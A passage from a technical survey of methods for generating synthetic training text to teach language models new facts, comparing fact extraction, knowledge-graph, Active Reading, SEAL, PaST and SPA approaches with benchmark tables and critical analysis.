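Wang, Renda and Mani take a more practical approach and fit a formula to experimental results. It predicts loss from the size of the model, the number of training tokens, the share of those tokens that come from rewrites, and the number of passes over the original text. The formula can help someone decide how much to spend on rewriting, but it doesn't predict how well a model recalls facts.

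## Generating text from extracted facts and from graphs that span documents

Asking a generator to paraphrase a passage or write about two entities leaves the choice of facts to the generator. Several methods control that choice by first turning the documents into a list of short statements or a stored graph, then requesting text for each statement or each path through the graph.

### From a database to sentences

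The earliest of these projects started from an existing graph built by people. In *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training* (2021), Agarwal, Ge and colleagues turned the English part of Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, into prose. They used about 45 million triples, such as (To Kill a Mockingbird, author, Harper Lee), covering some 6 million entities and 1,500 kinds of relation.

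To train a model to write sentences from triples, they searched the opening section of each subject's Wikipedia page for sentences that mention the object of a triple. This matched about 35% of the triples to 8 million sentences, which they used to fine-tune T5, a Google language model. Wikipedia usually gives a person's dates and occupation together, so the model learned to add an occupation even when it received only the dates. For example, it described the wrestler Neff Maiava as an Albanian actor. A short second round of fine-tuning, on a small dataset whose sentences match their triples exactly, reduced these errors.

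To write the corpus, the researchers grouped up to five triples about the same subject, favoring relations that often appear in the same sentence. Another model scored how well each generated sentence matched its triples, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 1%. This left about 18 million sentences. Human raters gave a sample of them 4.36 out of 5 for meaning, compared with 4.12 for a simpler system that wrote up each triple separately.

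Agarwal and colleagues added the sentences to the text that a retrieval model searches, which improved its answers to factual questions. Sentences worked better there than raw triples. They didn't test closed-book recall, so the result doesn't show that a model learns facts from such prose into its weights. The method needs a finished database, which a small source corpus rarely has. Later methods therefore have a language model extract the facts.

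### Covering every fact

Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how unevenly a generator covers a document when it has no list of facts to work from. They used six Wikipedia articles about sports events. Five of the events took place in 2023, after the training cutoff of their target model, GPT-4.

GPT-4 produced the synthetic QA in two ways. For the token-based sets, it kept writing questions and answers about each section until they reached ten times the section's length. For the fact-based sets, it first broke the article into "atomic facts", the simplest possible statements, with full names instead of pronouns, and then wrote ten questions and answers about each fact. Smaller versions of both sets had a tenth or half as much QA.

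The researchers estimate that even the largest token-based sets had no questions about roughly 20% of the facts. One fact about the 2023 Women's World Cup had more than 25 questions. Test questions written in the same way tend to miss the same facts. When the researchers switched to test questions written from the list of facts, the models trained on the middle-sized token-based sets scored 13% to 37% lower in relative terms on the five recent events.

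The evidence that fact-based sets also make better training text is weaker, because they were about twice as large. With ten questions per fact, they were 20 to 29 times as long as the article. Mecklenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their fact-based experiments therefore partly test the effect of adding tokens. To separate the effect of variety from that of longer training, they trained on five questions per fact for twice as many passes. Ten different questions per fact still did better on all six articles, though by only 3% to 5% on some. This is evidence that variety helps more than repetition, but it doesn't show whether fact-based questions work better than ordinary ones when the number of tokens is equal.

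*Knowledge-Instruct* ties every fact to a named entity. The generator lists the entities in a document, extracts facts about each one, and checks twice more for facts it missed. It then rewrites each fact to name its entity, removes duplicates, and paraphrases what remains. Finally, a template turns each paraphrase into the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about" the entity. The target model trains on these requests and answers, mixed with general instructions.

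One of the tests used 23 invented companies. GPT-4o wrote an overview, a product catalog and a quarterly financial report for each, and the researchers asked 690 questions about them. This is a cleaner test of new knowledge than QuALITY or SQuAD. Another test used questions from PopQA about obscure Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training text | Invented companies | PopQA, obscure pages |
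|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Original documents | 4.2% | 40.5% |
| 100 rewrites of each document | 17.7% | 49.2% |
| EntiGraph | 53.5% | 73.4% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8% | 76.8% |

The 28-point lead over EntiGraph on the company questions is partly due to the training stages. The EntiGraph model went through instruction tuning after learning the documents, and it had answered significantly more of these questions before that tuning. The comparison also didn't match token budgets. The documents also suit the higher-scoring method, since catalogs and financial reports consist largely of short facts about a named company.

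*Knowledge-Instruct* checks how much information the extraction loses. GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of the company questions with the full document in its prompt and 95.5% with only the extracted facts. On PopQA the scores were 99.0% and 97.1%. The extraction kept nearly all the information needed to answer these questions, though they are mostly about facts that are easy to extract.

### Links across documents

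*Synthesize-on-Graph* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph of the whole source corpus, whereas EntiGraph and the two fact-based methods above do not connect one document with another. A generator lists the entities in every paragraph, and two entities are linked if they occur in the same paragraph. The graph also records every paragraph in which each entity appears, so an entity that occurs in two documents connects them.

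To choose material, the software starts from one entity and a paragraph about it. It then moves to linked entities and picks the paragraphs about them whose embeddings are most similar to that of the starting paragraph. Of the resulting paths, it favors those whose entities it has used least. In the researchers' example, one document describes a company's finances favorably and mentions that the money its customers owe has grown by 35%. According to another document, growth above 30% brings a special risk of bad debts. A text written from both can include the conclusion that the company may be in trouble, which is in neither document.

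For most paths, the prompt asks for a story in which each passage leads causally to the next, followed by a question that requires the whole chain and a step-by-step answer. The software randomly pairs entities that have too few links to appear in many paths, and a second prompt asks the generator to compare them.

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate a synthetic corpus 4.5 times the size of the source. Training on it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 55.3% to 74.1% on MultiHop-RAG, whose questions draw on several articles. EntiGraph helped much less and stopped improving at about 1.5 times the source size. On QuALITY, where each question concerns a single text, Jiang and colleagues kept every path within one article and did slightly worse than EntiGraph. Cross-document text seems to be worth generating mainly when the questions also span documents. Longer paths did no better on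 MultiHop-RAG, where paths with one link gave 74.0% and paths with three gave 69.3%.

The comparisons of rare entities made the entities' frequencies much more even, but mentioning an entity more often doesn't necessarily add facts about it. The comparisons raised the MultiHop-RAG score by only 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions, and lowered the QuALITY score by 1.3 points.

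Asking for a causal story can also lead the generator to invent causes. In one printed sample, a music executive praises a colleague's leadership and then, on another subject, mentions that the label topped TikTok's charts for 2023. The generated story presents the chart result as evidence of what that leadership achieved. All three passages in this sample seem to come from the same interview, so it doesn't show a link across documents either. The comparison prompt forbids forced connections, but one sample pairs a complaint about disabled access in Las Vegas with a review of the Disney film *Wish* and concludes that both express frustration with the quality of entertainment.

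*EmbGen* (2026) does without a graph. It groups pieces of text whose embeddings are close together and writes questions and answers from each group.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGen*, add a way to spend the token budget on what the target model doesn't know. Their software extracts a detailed knowledge graph from the source text, then looks for gaps in the model's knowledge using a measure called expected calibration error. In general, this measure sorts statements into groups by how confident the model is in them and computes

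$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ statements are in group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are true, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is the model's average confidence that they are true. If every statement comes from a trusted document, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is 1 and the error is simply the confidence the model lacks. A model that gives a 60% chance to "Odile Marsh electrified the Skerrow Light in 1962" has an error of 0.4 on that statement.

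GraphGen gives priority to questions about rare facts where the error is large. To cover relations between several facts, it samples an entity's neighbors in the graph, including neighbors of neighbors, and it varies the style of the questions and answers. Choosing facts this way should help most when the model already knows much of the source corpus. It should help less with private documents, because the model lacks almost every fact in them and few can be skipped. A model may also need more training on facts it is confident about, given Calderon and colleagues' evidence that models fail to recall some facts they have stored.

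### One fact per request

The largest test of writing from facts is *AFCS*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026). They examined 200 facts that were lost when a generator worked from passages. Three kinds stood out: people and places mentioned in passing, single rows of tables and lists, and exact dates reduced to a year.

In atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis (AFCS), each request gives the generator a particular fact, which the output must state, and the text around that fact. Unlike document rewriting, AFCS does not leave the selection of content to the generator.

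Extraction uses separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and ordinary prose, and stores each fact with the source text that supports it. A second pass checks each fact against that text and discards any that are unsupported. The generator then writes summaries, rewrites, continuations of a given opening, and questions. For a question, the prompt fixes the answer in advance, so if the fact is that a novel came out on 11 July 1960, the question has to ask for the full date.

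The method extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and produced 142 million pieces of training text. The researchers checked a sample of 500 articles by hand and found that 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct and that the method had extracted 87.6% of the facts in the articles. It found 82.4% of the facts in lists and tables, compared with 48.7% for a single general-purpose prompt.

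The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, for 20 billion tokens on each kind of text made from the same articles. They tested it on SimpleQA and the full PopQA set without giving it access to the articles.

| Training text | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 23.1% |
| Original articles | 3.9% | 25.2% |
| EntiGraph's pair texts | 3.9% | 23.5% |
| Questions by Mecklenburg and colleagues' method | 4.8% | 25.3% |
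| Maini and colleagues' four styles | 4.0% | 25.7% |
| Su and colleagues' five prompts | 4.0% | 26.4% |
| AFCS | 5.6% | 29.8% |

On PopQA, ordinary rewriting barely improved on the original articles, while AFCS added more than four points. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 32.0% with the original articles and 37.2% with AFCS. At 7 billion parameters, AFCS beat Maini and colleagues' styles by nearly six points for pages with fewer than 1,000 views a month. For the most visited pages, it did no better than the untrained model.

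EntiGraph's poor result doesn't show that it works badly on small corpora. Twenty billion tokens spread over 6.7 million articles is about 3,000 tokens per article, whereas EntiGraph generated about 1.7 million tokens for each QuALITY text. At 3,000 tokens, a generator has to leave some facts out, so the choice of what to include matters a great deal. When the output is hundreds of times longer than the source, the generator has many more chances to cover minor facts without being instructed to.

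Wang and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time, keeping the training budget fixed. When the generator worked from chunks of text instead of facts, PopQA accuracy fell to 27.4%. Writing only questions and answers gave 27.0%. Allowing just one question per fact lowered this to 25.7%, and dropping half of the facts while asking more about the rest lowered it to 24.8%. The number of facts, the number of times each appears, and mixing prose with questions therefore all seem to matter. Skipping the check for unsupported facts made almost no difference, probably because most of the extracted facts were already correct.

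The researchers tested whether AFCS covers more facts by having a language model judge whether the synthetic text for each article stated particular facts from it. AFCS covered 85.1% of the facts, compared with 77.0% for Su and colleagues' prompts and 73.0% for Maini and colleagues' styles. The gap was wider for articles with at least 100 facts, where AFCS covered 82.5% and the other two methods covered 66.5% and 61.2%, respectively. The reference facts have the same subject, relation and value format that AFCS extracts, which may favor AFCS somewhat.

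On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the articles contain the answers to 55.5% of the questions, but the 7-billion-parameter model still answered only 6.2% correctly after AFCS training. When it had 64 attempts at each question, at least one was right for 37.5% of them, up from 29.6% before training. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but many of the answers were probably stored in the weights without being the model's most likely output.

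### What a short statement leaves out

A list of facts lets a developer count what was extracted and check it against the source. A missing table row shows up as a missing entry, and a wrong date can be compared with one sentence of the source. The developer can also divide training text evenly among the facts, so that a detail mentioned once can get as many questions as the document's main subject. But errors and omissions in the list carry over into the generated text, and much of what a document conveys is hard to express as a list of facts.

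Suppose the Skerrow pamphlet has this paragraph about the last keeper: "Tom Arkle left the rock in 1963. The harbor board recorded a resignation. His daughter believed he had been pushed out, but she was nine at the time, and no letter survives. Until then the lamp had failed only twice, both times in fog." An extractor looking for the simplest statements might produce the following.

| Extracted fact | What is missing |
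|---|---|
| Tom Arkle left the Skerrow rock in 1963. | Nothing |
| Tom Arkle resigned. | That this is the board's version |
| Tom Arkle's daughter believed he had been pushed out. | The reason to doubt her |
| No letter survives. | What the letter would have settled |
| The Skerrow lamp failed twice. | The period, and the fog |

Each entry is close to the source, but the entries omit the paragraph's main point, that nobody knows why Arkle left. If the generator writes ten questions about each fact separately, the target model will learn with some confidence that Arkle resigned, and may also learn that he was pushed out. A paraphrase of the whole paragraph would probably have kept the dispute, even if it left out the fog.

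Real extractions have the same weakness. One of Mecklenburg and colleagues' facts, from the article on the 2018 men's World Cup, is "Peru last appeared in 1982." In the article, this refers to Peru's last appearance before 2018, but out of context it is false, because Peru played in 2018. Another fact, "India had a 302-run win against Sri Lanka", omits the tournament and the year. Both follow the instruction to avoid pronouns, so that instruction is not enough to make a statement complete and accurate out of context.

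The format of the facts matters too. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their method that allowed only standard triples, with a recognized entity as the subject. It scored 25.1% on PopQA, lower than the version that worked from chunks of text and slightly lower than the original articles. AFCS itself allows looser statements. One of its facts is that Ng Sui trained in mainland China because the equipment in Hong Kong was not good enough and training time was too short. Another is that the researcher Edzard Ernst found no published evidence that a therapy called zero balancing works. A triple has no natural place for the reason in the first fact or the absence of evidence in the second.

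AFCS supplies the surrounding text with each fact, so the generator can restore a qualification that the extracted statement lost. This doesn't help with points that were never extracted or that emerge only over several pages. Keeping the original text in the training data, as Su and colleagues do, would preserve such points, but only in one wording.

*Scaling Knowledge Graph Construction through Synthetic Data Generation and Distillation* reports that large models cost too much to build graphs from large corpora, while smaller ones produce incomplete and inconsistent graphs. The paper addresses this by fine-tuning a smaller model on documents paired with good graphs. For a few hundred manuals, a large model is affordable, and the harder problem is deciding which statements can safely be separated from their context.

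## Letting the generator choose how to study: Active Reading and reward-trained generators

In all the methods described so far, a person writes the prompts, and the generator applies the same ones to every document. A list of prize winners and a company's annual report get the same kinds of paraphrases, pair texts or questions. Lin and colleagues instead ask the generator to propose ways of studying each document, a method they call Active Reading. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trains the generator, rewarding it when the target model learns well from what it wrote.

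### Active Reading

The method first prompts the generator with a document to propose strategies for learning its contents. It then gives the generator the document again with one of those strategies to apply. Each strategy gets its own request, so a document with ten strategies yields ten different kinds of text.

For one document, the Wikipedia article on an engineering prize called the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the generator proposed making a timeline of the winners and looking for patterns, writing a song or rhyme with their names, and associating them with familiar people or events. The resulting timeline lists Lawrence J. Fogel under 2006, and the song has a line about his winning in "two thousand six". The association text connects John J. Hopfield, the 2009 winner, with the Hopfield network.

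The timeline and the song put the year before the name, while the association text puts the name first. If each text covers all the winners, the target model trains on both directions, which is valuable because of the reversal curse. The strategies can also bring facts together when no prompt asks for that pair. A timeline of the Skerrow pamphlet would put Marsh's electrification right before Arkle's departure, if the whole pamphlet fits in the prompt. But asking for familiar associations can lead the generator to add things the document doesn't mention.

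Lin and colleagues wrote two versions of the first prompt. In the task-agnostic version, they ask for strategies specific to the document that would help someone remember everything in it, and they don't mention a test.

In the task-specific version, the prompt describes a user who is studying for a trivia competition. The generator writes questions covering every piece of information in the document, then a general strategy for memorizing the kind of information in each question. Only the strategies go into the second stage. The questions are meant to direct attention to details, as a list of extracted facts does, and to produce a wider range of strategies. For other tests, the prompt can describe a different task, such as expert financial analysis.

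### The expert-domain experiment

The researchers compared Active Reading with simpler methods on two source corpora, the Wikipedia pages behind SimpleWikiQA and the company disclosures behind FinanceBench. They generated about 4 billion words with each method, then trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps (about 10 billion tokens, a tenth of them general web text). GPT-4o graded the answers.

The SimpleWikiQA pages make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, so the average page received well over half a million words of synthetic text. That is closer to the amount EntiGraph generated per article on QuALITY than to the 3,000 tokens per article in the AFCS comparison.

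| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, all questions | FinanceBench, information extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42% | 6.00% | 3.93% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 10.49% | 18.43% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 17.64% | 43.87% |
| Synthetic QA | 47.87% | 17.16% | 44.23% |
| Active Reading, task-agnostic | 63.33% | 26.83% | 66.18% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.25% | 25.16% | 61.49% |
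| Paraphrases, synthetic QA and Active Reading | 66.66% | 26.12% | 64.45% |

On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading beat synthetic QA by at least 15 points and did about as well as the untrained model with the right page in its prompt. It had a similar lead on the information-extraction questions. Mixing in paraphrases and synthetic QA made little difference.

Synthetic QA was far better than paraphrasing on SimpleWikiQA but no better on FinanceBench. This may be because the question-writing prompt specifies answers that are as concise as possible and includes examples about where a species of worm lives. Its output therefore probably resembles SimpleWikiQA's trivia more than FinanceBench's questions about company accounts.

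Describing the test to the generator had mixed effects. The task-specific version scored three points higher than the task-agnostic one on SimpleWikiQA, but almost five points lower on information extraction and nearly two points lower on FinanceBench as a whole. Active Reading's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the generator having that description.

The researchers also trained on smaller samples of each synthetic corpus for SimpleWikiQA to see how accuracy grows with the amount of text. Accuracy from paraphrasing leveled off quickly. Synthetic QA did well at small sizes but then leveled off too, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. In the 2025 preprint, Lin and colleagues stated that greater diversity explains Active Reading's advantage. In the version published in 2026, they report the same scores but call this explanation a hypothesis.

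Paraphrasing and synthetic QA each used a single fixed prompt, whereas Active Reading in effect used many prompts per document. The results therefore don't show whether it matters that the generator chose the strategies. A person might do as well by writing several good prompts and applying them to every document.

The researchers also left out EntiGraph, because Yang and colleagues had found that synthetic QA worked better. But that finding comes from much smaller synthetic corpora, and EntiGraph was still improving at the largest of these. Synthetic QA levels off in the larger experiment, so EntiGraph might have overtaken it there.

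Each target model scored higher when the generator was its own size. With task-specific Active Reading, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.25% after training on text from an 8-billion-parameter generator and 62.26% on text from a 70-billion-parameter one. The 70-billion-parameter target model scored 77.14% with the larger generator and 71.52% with the smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may learn best from text close to what they already understand, perhaps even text they wrote themselves.

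The same comparison lists a score of 75.76% for the 70-billion-parameter model before any training. This is probably an error, since the paper elsewhere reports a score of 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on the full SimpleQA set. It's therefore unclear how much the 70-billion-parameter model learned.

### SEAL: rewarding text that teaches

In Active Reading, the generator chooses its own study strategies but gets no feedback on how well they work. It will keep proposing a strategy such as writing songs even if the target model learns nothing from them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* introduces SEAL, a method that provides this feedback through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well.

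In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B is both the generator and the target model. Its prompt asks for a list of implications of a passage, an idea taken from Akyürek and colleagues' deductive closure training. For the Skerrow pamphlet, one implication might be that the lighthouse had no electric lamp in 1961. One round of training works like this:

1. The researchers take 50 passages from SQuAD's training set, along with the questions and reference answers written for them.
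2. The model writes five different lists of implications for each passage.
3. Each list is used to train a temporary copy of the model. This step uses LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The researchers repeat it with three random seeds.
4. Each copy answers the questions about its passage without seeing the passage, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers.
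5. For each passage, the researchers keep the list with the best average score. They fine-tune the original model to write those 50 lists when given the corresponding passages.

The updated model then starts the next round with new passages. It has to write new lists each round, because a list that worked well for training the earlier version may not work well for the updated one.

The last step looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but it follows from the aim of maximizing the expected reward. Suppose there are $N$ passages $C_i$ and $M$ lists $y_{ij}$ for each, and let the reward $r_{ij}$ be 1 for a list the researchers keep and 0 otherwise. If the rewards are treated as fixed, the gradient of the training loss is approximately

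$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\sum_{i,j} \frac{r_{ij}}{NM}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{ij} \mid C_i).$$

The rejected lists contribute nothing to the sum, so training reduces to next-token prediction on the lists that worked. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

Computing the reward in SEAL is slow because each grade requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. In most reinforcement learning for language models, grading an output takes only a single run of another model or a simple text comparison. With 50 passages, five lists per passage and three seeds per list, a round of SEAL needs 750 training runs, or about six hours on two Nvidia H100 GPUs. The researchers ran two rounds. After that, the generator can write text about new passages without any further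 rewards.

### SEAL's results

The researchers tested SEAL on 200 other SQuAD passages with 974 questions. They trained a separate copy of the model on each passage in one condition, and a single model on all 200, using five lists per passage, in the second. A later, expanded version of the paper changed the scores in the second condition and added a test with 2,067 passages. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reproduces the newer figures.

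| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages, original | 200 passages, revised | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% | 29.0% |
| Passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Passages and Qwen's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Passages and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% | 59.4% | 49.2% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% | 58.2% | 46.4% |

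The higher revised scores for 200 passages probably come mainly from training all the weights, since the original runs used LoRA.

The original paper emphasized that a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to write better training text than GPT-4.1. With one passage at a time, the lead was 0.7 points, less than half the standard error of a score on 974 questions. In the revised figures, GPT-4.1's text is slightly ahead at 200 passages and clearly ahead at 2,067. SEAL's improvement over the same generator before reward training is more convincing, at 2.8 to 7.6 points across all conditions. Reward training brought a small model most of the way to the standard of a much stronger one, which could be useful to someone who can't send documents to an outside company.

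A change of prompt can achieve as much, however. In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues repeated the one-passage experiment with four other prompts.

| Request to the generator | Before reward training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
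| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, a larger gain than two rounds of reward training produced with the original prompt. Asking for rewrites worked equally well. In one of the researchers' examples, reward training made the output much longer, so some of SEAL's gain may come from writing more. Length can't be the only factor, since asking for a very long list did worse than asking for a long one.

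Reward training still helped with every prompt, and combining it with the request for rewrites gave the best score. The researchers reported gains of roughly 6 to 11 points, but the prompt for a long list gained only 2.5 points over two rounds. Developers should probably try several prompts before using reward training. The benefit also seems to shrink as the synthetic corpus grows, according to Tang and colleagues in *SPA*.

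### PaST: rewarding recall instead

SEAL assumes that the target model will answer better if it trains on better text. *Knowledge is Not Enough* suggests that the model may already have learned the facts but be poor at using them. Its method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), does not change the generator. Instead, it rewards the target model for answering questions from memory, then transfers the resulting skill to other models trained on different documents.

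The process begins with a set of practice documents that come with questions. The researchers train a model on these documents and on synthetic text about them, which gives the weights $\theta_{\text{practice}}$. They then apply reinforcement learning. The model answers questions about the documents without seeing them, GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and training makes good answers more likely. This gives the weights $\theta_{\text{practice}}^{\text{RL}}$. The "skill vector" is the difference:

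$$v = \theta_{\text{practice}}^{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{practice}}.$$

For a new source corpus, they train the original model on the new documents and synthetic text, then add the vector:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{new}} + v.$$

The new documents need no questions and no reinforcement learning.

Tang, Wang and Zhang argue that the weight changes from training on documents and from reinforcement learning can be added together without damaging either. They compared the two sets of changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 0 in almost every part of the network, whereas two separate rounds of training on documents produced clearly correlated changes. This suggests that reinforcement learning and training on documents change the weights in different ways. It is weak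 evidence that one change contains knowledge and the other skill, because unrelated changes to millions of numbers almost always have a cosine similarity near 0.

The test scores are more informative. On SQuAD, the researchers added the vector to models trained on the passages and Qwen's own implications.

| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 39.7% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
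| Vector from 50 practice passages | 50.8% | 58.9% | 47.4% |
| Vector from two rounds of 50 | 56.9% | 58.7% | 49.2% |

In the one-passage condition, the vector raised accuracy by 17.2 points without any change to the synthetic text. The second round of practice started from the first round's vector and used new passages, to keep the vector from depending on particular facts. A single round with 100 passages did worse, at 49.9%.

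PaST beat SEAL by only half a point on 200 passages, though the paper describes it as consistently better. Training on GPT-4.1's implications with no vector did about as well as PaST on 200 passages and equally well on 2,067. PaST had a large advantage only when the model learned one passage at a time, and even there SEAL scored 55.6% with the rewriting prompt, close to PaST's 56.9%.

The researchers also tried longer documents, which average more than 21,000 tokens in the test set LooGLE. With a vector from ten practice documents, accuracy on 50 others rose from 30.1% to 38.1%. On the first ten of those documents, the order of the steps made a large difference:

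| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the new documents, with no vector | 32.9% |
| Train the reinforced practice model on the new documents | 30.3% |
| Add the vector, then train on the new documents | 36.5% |
| Train on the new documents, then add the vector | 44.6% |

Applying reinforcement learning to the new documents themselves reached 46.2%, but it took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 GPUs and needed questions about each document. The vector provided most of that gain with no further training.

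These results fit Calderon and colleagues' distinction between storing a fact and recalling it. If a vector learned from other documents improves answers about new ones, the model had probably learned more from training on the new documents than its earlier score suggested. But the practice questions come from the same datasets as the test questions, so the vector may also encode habits that suit those tests, such as giving short answers or guessing sensibly. Adding the vector to a model that was never trained on the new documents would show how much of the gain comes from such habits.

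In a separate experiment on using software tools from memory, a vector learned from film-related tools raised the average success rate in 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%. The vector therefore carries over to new subjects, at least when the kind of task stays the same.

### What each method knows about the test

None of these methods uses the test questions to generate text or train on it, but some use information about the type of test, which paraphrasing and EntiGraph don't use.

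| Method | Information used besides the source corpus |
|---|---|
| Active Reading, task-agnostic | None |
| Active Reading, task-specific | A description of the test |
| SEAL | Questions and answers about up to 100 other SQuAD passages |
| PaST on SQuAD | Questions and answers about 100 other SQuAD passages |
| PaST on LooGLE | Questions and answers about 10 other LooGLE documents |

A generator rewarded for good answers to SQuAD's short factual questions should learn to write text full of short, separate facts. Zweiger and colleagues observe that SEAL's output seems to develop this style, which might work less well for QuALITY's more interpretive questions. SEAL's lead over an untrained generator therefore comes both from writing text that is easier to learn from and from writing text that suits SQuAD's questions.

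Testing a SQuAD-trained generator on another kind of document and question would help separate them. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's developers, told VentureBeat that the team had not yet tested whether the method carries over to entirely new domains or model architectures.

The need for questions is also a practical obstacle. A company with a few hundred manuals could run Active Reading on them immediately. To train its own version of SEAL on the same scale, it would first have to write about 500 questions with reliable answers, assuming five per passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself with the passage in its prompt. That would remove most of the work, but a generator that omits a detail from the training text may also omit it from the questions, and would then receive full reward despite the omission.

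Even task-agnostic Active Reading had some indirect help in the expert-domain experiment. Lin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 steps and reported its best score, which uses the test to decide when to stop training. They did this for every method, so it can explain little of a 15-point lead, but it makes small differences less reliable. The source corpus for SimpleWikiQA also contained only pages known to contain the answers, whereas someone with a real collection of documents doesn't know in advance which ones people will ask about. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers added other Wikipedia pages without changing the training recipe.

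## Comparisons at equal token budgets, and whether diversity explains them

The Active Reading experiments left open whether a person could match Active Reading by writing several good prompts. Tang and colleagues tested this with SPA (Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation), which applies the same hand-written prompts to every document. They compared SPA with the main earlier methods at equal token budgets, on tests previously used to evaluate those methods.

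### Seven fixed prompts

SPA repeatedly gives the generator a document with one of seven prompts, and each prompt supplies about a seventh of the synthetic corpus. It uses no list of entities, strategy stage or reward. Tang and colleagues based the prompts on research into how people learn. The last column of the table gives accuracy on SQuAD after training on 22 million tokens from each prompt alone. Training on the same number of tokens from all seven together gave 87.68%.

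| Prompt | What the generator writes | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Key concepts | Explanations of the main concepts, one at a time | 78.95% |
| Mind map | An outline of how the concepts relate | 81.93% |
| Implications | A list of direct and indirect consequences | 85.52% |
| Critical-thinking QA | Questions that ask the reader to compare, justify or evaluate, with answers | 84.70% |
| Case study | A formal case study that keeps the key details | 83.57% |
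| Discussion | A conversation between two readers of the text | 84.29% |
| Teacher | A step-by-step explanation for students new to the text | 83.68% |

The outputs overlap more than the names suggest. For a passage about Sunnyside, a neighborhood of Fresno, California, most of the "implications" restate the passage. All seven printed samples mention that William P. Bell designed the local golf course, so the target model would be trained on this fact in an outline, a conversation and a lesson, among other formats.

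No single prompt matched the full set, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the prompts complement one another. But the best of them, implications, came within 2.2 percentage points, or 21 of the 974 questions. The researchers also removed the prompts one by one, keeping the total at 22 million tokens:

| Prompts left | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.68% | 86.06% | 87.27% | 87.68% | 85.01% | 88.19% | 85.52% |

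The best score came from just two prompts, implications and critical-thinking QA. Accuracy varies by up to three points from one column to the next without a clear trend, so much of the variation is probably noise. On QuALITY, with 27 million tokens, the same two prompts gave 51.51% and all seven gave 52.26%. That gap is about one standard error, though Tang and colleagues take the result as a sign that different tests favor different prompts. Two contrasting prompts may provide most of the benefit, at least at these budgets.

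### Results at the largest budgets

For SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B was both the generator and the target model, and it wrote up to 3,200 texts about each of the 200 passages. For QuALITY, the generator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For MultiHop-RAG, the generator was GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers trained two target models.

| Training text | SQuAD, 120M tokens | QuALITY, 455M tokens | MultiHop-RAG, 15M tokens (Qwen2.5-7B) | MultiHop-RAG, 15M tokens (Llama 3 8B) |
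|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% | 73.16% |
| SEAL | 74.23% | – | – | – |
| Paraphrases | 86.86% | – | – | – |
| Synthetic QA | 89.63% | 52.33% | – | – |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22% | 85.42% | 84.31% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% | 88.36% |

SPA comes first in every column, but some of its margins are not clear, contrary to Tang and colleagues' description. The standard error of a score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of $n$ questions answered correctly. For SPA, it is 0.9 points on SQuAD and 0.7 on QuALITY. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.3 points on SQuAD and 1.0 on QuALITY.

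On SQuAD, SPA led Active Reading by 10 questions and synthetic QA by 16, which is too few to rank the three. All three also score close to the ceiling of 91.38%, which Qwen2.5-7B reaches with the passage in its prompt. SPA's leads over paraphrasing (43 questions) and SEAL (166) are real differences.

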